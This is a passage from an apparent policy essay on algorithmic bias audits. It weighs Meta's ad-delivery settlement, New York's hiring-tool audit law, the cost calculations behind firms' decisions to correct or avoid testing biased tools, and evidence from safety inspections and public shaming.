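An advertiser could instead run a separate campaign for each group and divide the budget so that the combined audience is balanced. In tests by Imana and colleagues, this reached more people in every group than Meta's system and cost advertisers less. *Into the Unknown* (2026) explores the same approach, but notes that platforms forbid American advertisers to target housing, credit and job advertisements by demographic group. Meta would probably have to split the budgets itself, or let advertisers use something like location as a proxy.

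The Justice Department said court oversight would last until June 27, 2026. *Into the Unknown*, from May, still describes the system as operating. The department's case page, last updated in January 2025, lists five reviews by Guidehouse and none for any later period. It is unclear whether Meta has kept to the targets since the oversight was due to end. The job and credit advertisements give reason to doubt that the system performs as well without a target.

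### When a correction pays

A company that cared only about money would correct a fault if

cost of correction < (chance of a penalty × size of the penalty) + other expected losses

Suppose a hiring tool advances women at 0.6 times the rate of men, and correcting it would cost $50,000. Fines under New York City's Local Law 144 can reach $547,500 over a year. If the city could impose that much for a low ratio, and had a 1% chance of noticing, the expected penalty would be $5,475. The company would correct the tool only if it expected to lose at least another $44,525 in other ways, such as lawsuits, lost customers and embarrassment. With a 10% chance of detection, the expected penalty would be $54,750, more than the cost of the correction.

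But the city can't fine anyone for a low ratio, so the fine for the disparity is zero however likely detection is. Pressure from applicants, lawyers and customers would have to account for the whole $50,000.

The calculation also depends on who pays. If 100 employers use the same tool and each expects to lose $5,475 from a hypothetical fine for low ratios, no single employer would spend $50,000 on a correction. Together they expect to lose $547,500, and the vendor could correct the tool once for all of them. A penalty on the vendor, or pressure from a group of large customers, would therefore be more likely to get the tool corrected than the same penalty spread over employers who act separately.

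Organisations need little pressure to make cheap corrections. Twitter used software to decide which part of a picture to show in a preview, and users noticed that it seemed to select white faces more often. *Can AI be Auditable?* reports that outside researchers and Twitter's own team confirmed the bias, and that Twitter stopped using the software for most previews. It could show the whole picture instead. Meta's correction was more elaborate, but Meta could pass much of the cost to advertisers. Organisations are less likely to correct a fault that is also the source of their profit. Platforms in Europe can reject their auditors' recommendations if they give reasons, and X rejected the ones on systemic risk.

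### Reasons not to look

A bad audit result is a legal risk even if the employer never publishes it. An employer can be liable for unequal effects it never noticed, but one that knew about a disparity and carried on looks much worse in court. Rejected applicants may also have no case without figures only the employer can produce.

Suppose an employer has a biased tool that it has never tested. It might put its chance of losing a lawsuit at 2% and the cost at $400,000, an expected loss of $8,000. If it tests the tool, finds the bias and does nothing, the report could surface in court. The chance of losing might then rise to 5% and the cost to $800,000, an expected loss of $40,000. Correcting the tool would cost $50,000, so an employer that already had the bad result would leave the tool alone. An employer that could choose whether to test would not do so, because testing would increase its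 expected loss by $32,000 without helping applicants.

An employer that is confident in its tool has less to fear from an audit, since a good result could help in court, so voluntary audits will tend to come from companies that expect to do well. A legal duty to audit removes the choice, at least for companies that accept that the law covers them, but it does not make correcting the tool cheaper than a lawsuit. A legislator could change that by combining a temporary safe harbour with a penalty for companies that fail to act on a bad result.

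### Inspectors who could impose penalties

Workplace safety inspectors can order employers to correct the faults they find, and their inspections can reduce injuries. California's safety agency chose some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection at random. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these with 409 similar workplaces that were eligible but not chosen. Relative to the comparison group, injury rates fell by 9.4% and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. The researchers found no sign that inspected companies lost jobs or sales, or were more likely to close.

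Because the agency chose at random, the result is much better evidence of cause than the face-analysis comparison. The researchers also counted injuries. A study that counted the hazards recorded on inspectors' forms might only have shown that employers had become better at passing inspections. The Gujarat pollution experiment had the same strength, and there too a regulator that could impose serious penalties backed the auditors.

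An inspector in California could cite and fine an employer for a missing machine guard and require it to fix the hazard by a set date, but a bias auditor in New York has none of these powers. The study can't show how much of the benefit came from the fines, since inspectors also pointed out hazards that some employers may have been glad to fix. A missing guard is also easier to recognise and fix than a bias whose cause nobody knows.

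Publicity appears to add to the effect of penalties. In *Regulation by Shaming*, Johnson (2020) studied press releases that the federal safety agency issued about workplaces with large fines. Nearby workplaces in the same industry then committed fewer violations, and Johnson estimated that the agency would have needed 210 more inspections to achieve the same improvement as one press release. Amazon and Kairos could also read about *Gender Shades*, but they still had wide gaps six months later. One plausible reason for the difference is that employers who read the press releases knew an inspector might visit and fine them next.

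### Do audits crowd out stronger rules?

The AI Now Institute thinks that focusing on audits strengthens the companies that audits are supposed to restrain. Companies hold the data, pay for many of the audits and help to write the standards, so they have a large say in what counts as a problem. People who suffer harm have to prove it with far fewer resources. A legislature that has required an audit may feel it has dealt with the issue, when it could have banned the practice or limited what companies can do with people's data.

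One argument for audits is that lawmakers and judges need evidence before they will impose anything stronger, and that audits have supplied it. The campaigns over face analysis support this view. Civil rights groups used *Gender Shades* to campaign against police use of the technology. Amazon shareholders cited it in a letter asking the company to stop selling face recognition to the police, and Kamala Harris, then a senator, referred to it in letters to federal agencies. San Francisco, Oakland and Somerville banned their own officials from using face recognition in 2019, the year after the study. An audit that led only to more accurate software could have weakened the campaign, because police could then have bought the corrected product. But campaigners also objected to the surveillance itself, which better accuracy would not address.

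The Meta case gives some support to each side. Outside audits helped to bring about a federal lawsuit, so in this case they did not prevent legal action. But the settlement resolved the discrimination charge with percentage targets that were negotiated with Meta and checked by a firm Meta proposed. It also ended the lawsuit before a court could decide whether the original system was lawful, so the case set no precedent for other platforms. The Justice Department might have won more at trial, but it might also have lost and got nothing.

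Whether an organisation fixes a problem depends a lot on who starts the audit. In the face-analysis, health-care and advertising cases, outsiders chose the targets and didn't need the company's permission to publish. AI Now's criticism applies better to audits that a company commissions to satisfy a procedure. Even outside audits have a modest record. Birhane and colleagues reviewed hundreds of academic audits and rarely found a concrete consequence, so the famous successes are a poor guide to what audits usually achieve. Amsterdam abandoned Smart Check because of a test, but it had kept the power to do so and had an official willing to use it.

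New York is the hardest case for defenders of audits. Industry lobbying narrowed Local Law 144, and the city has since ordered a study but has not set a minimum ratio or banned any kind of hiring tool. AI Now would predict this outcome, but if the council had not been able to offer the same lobbyists an audit law, it might have passed nothing.
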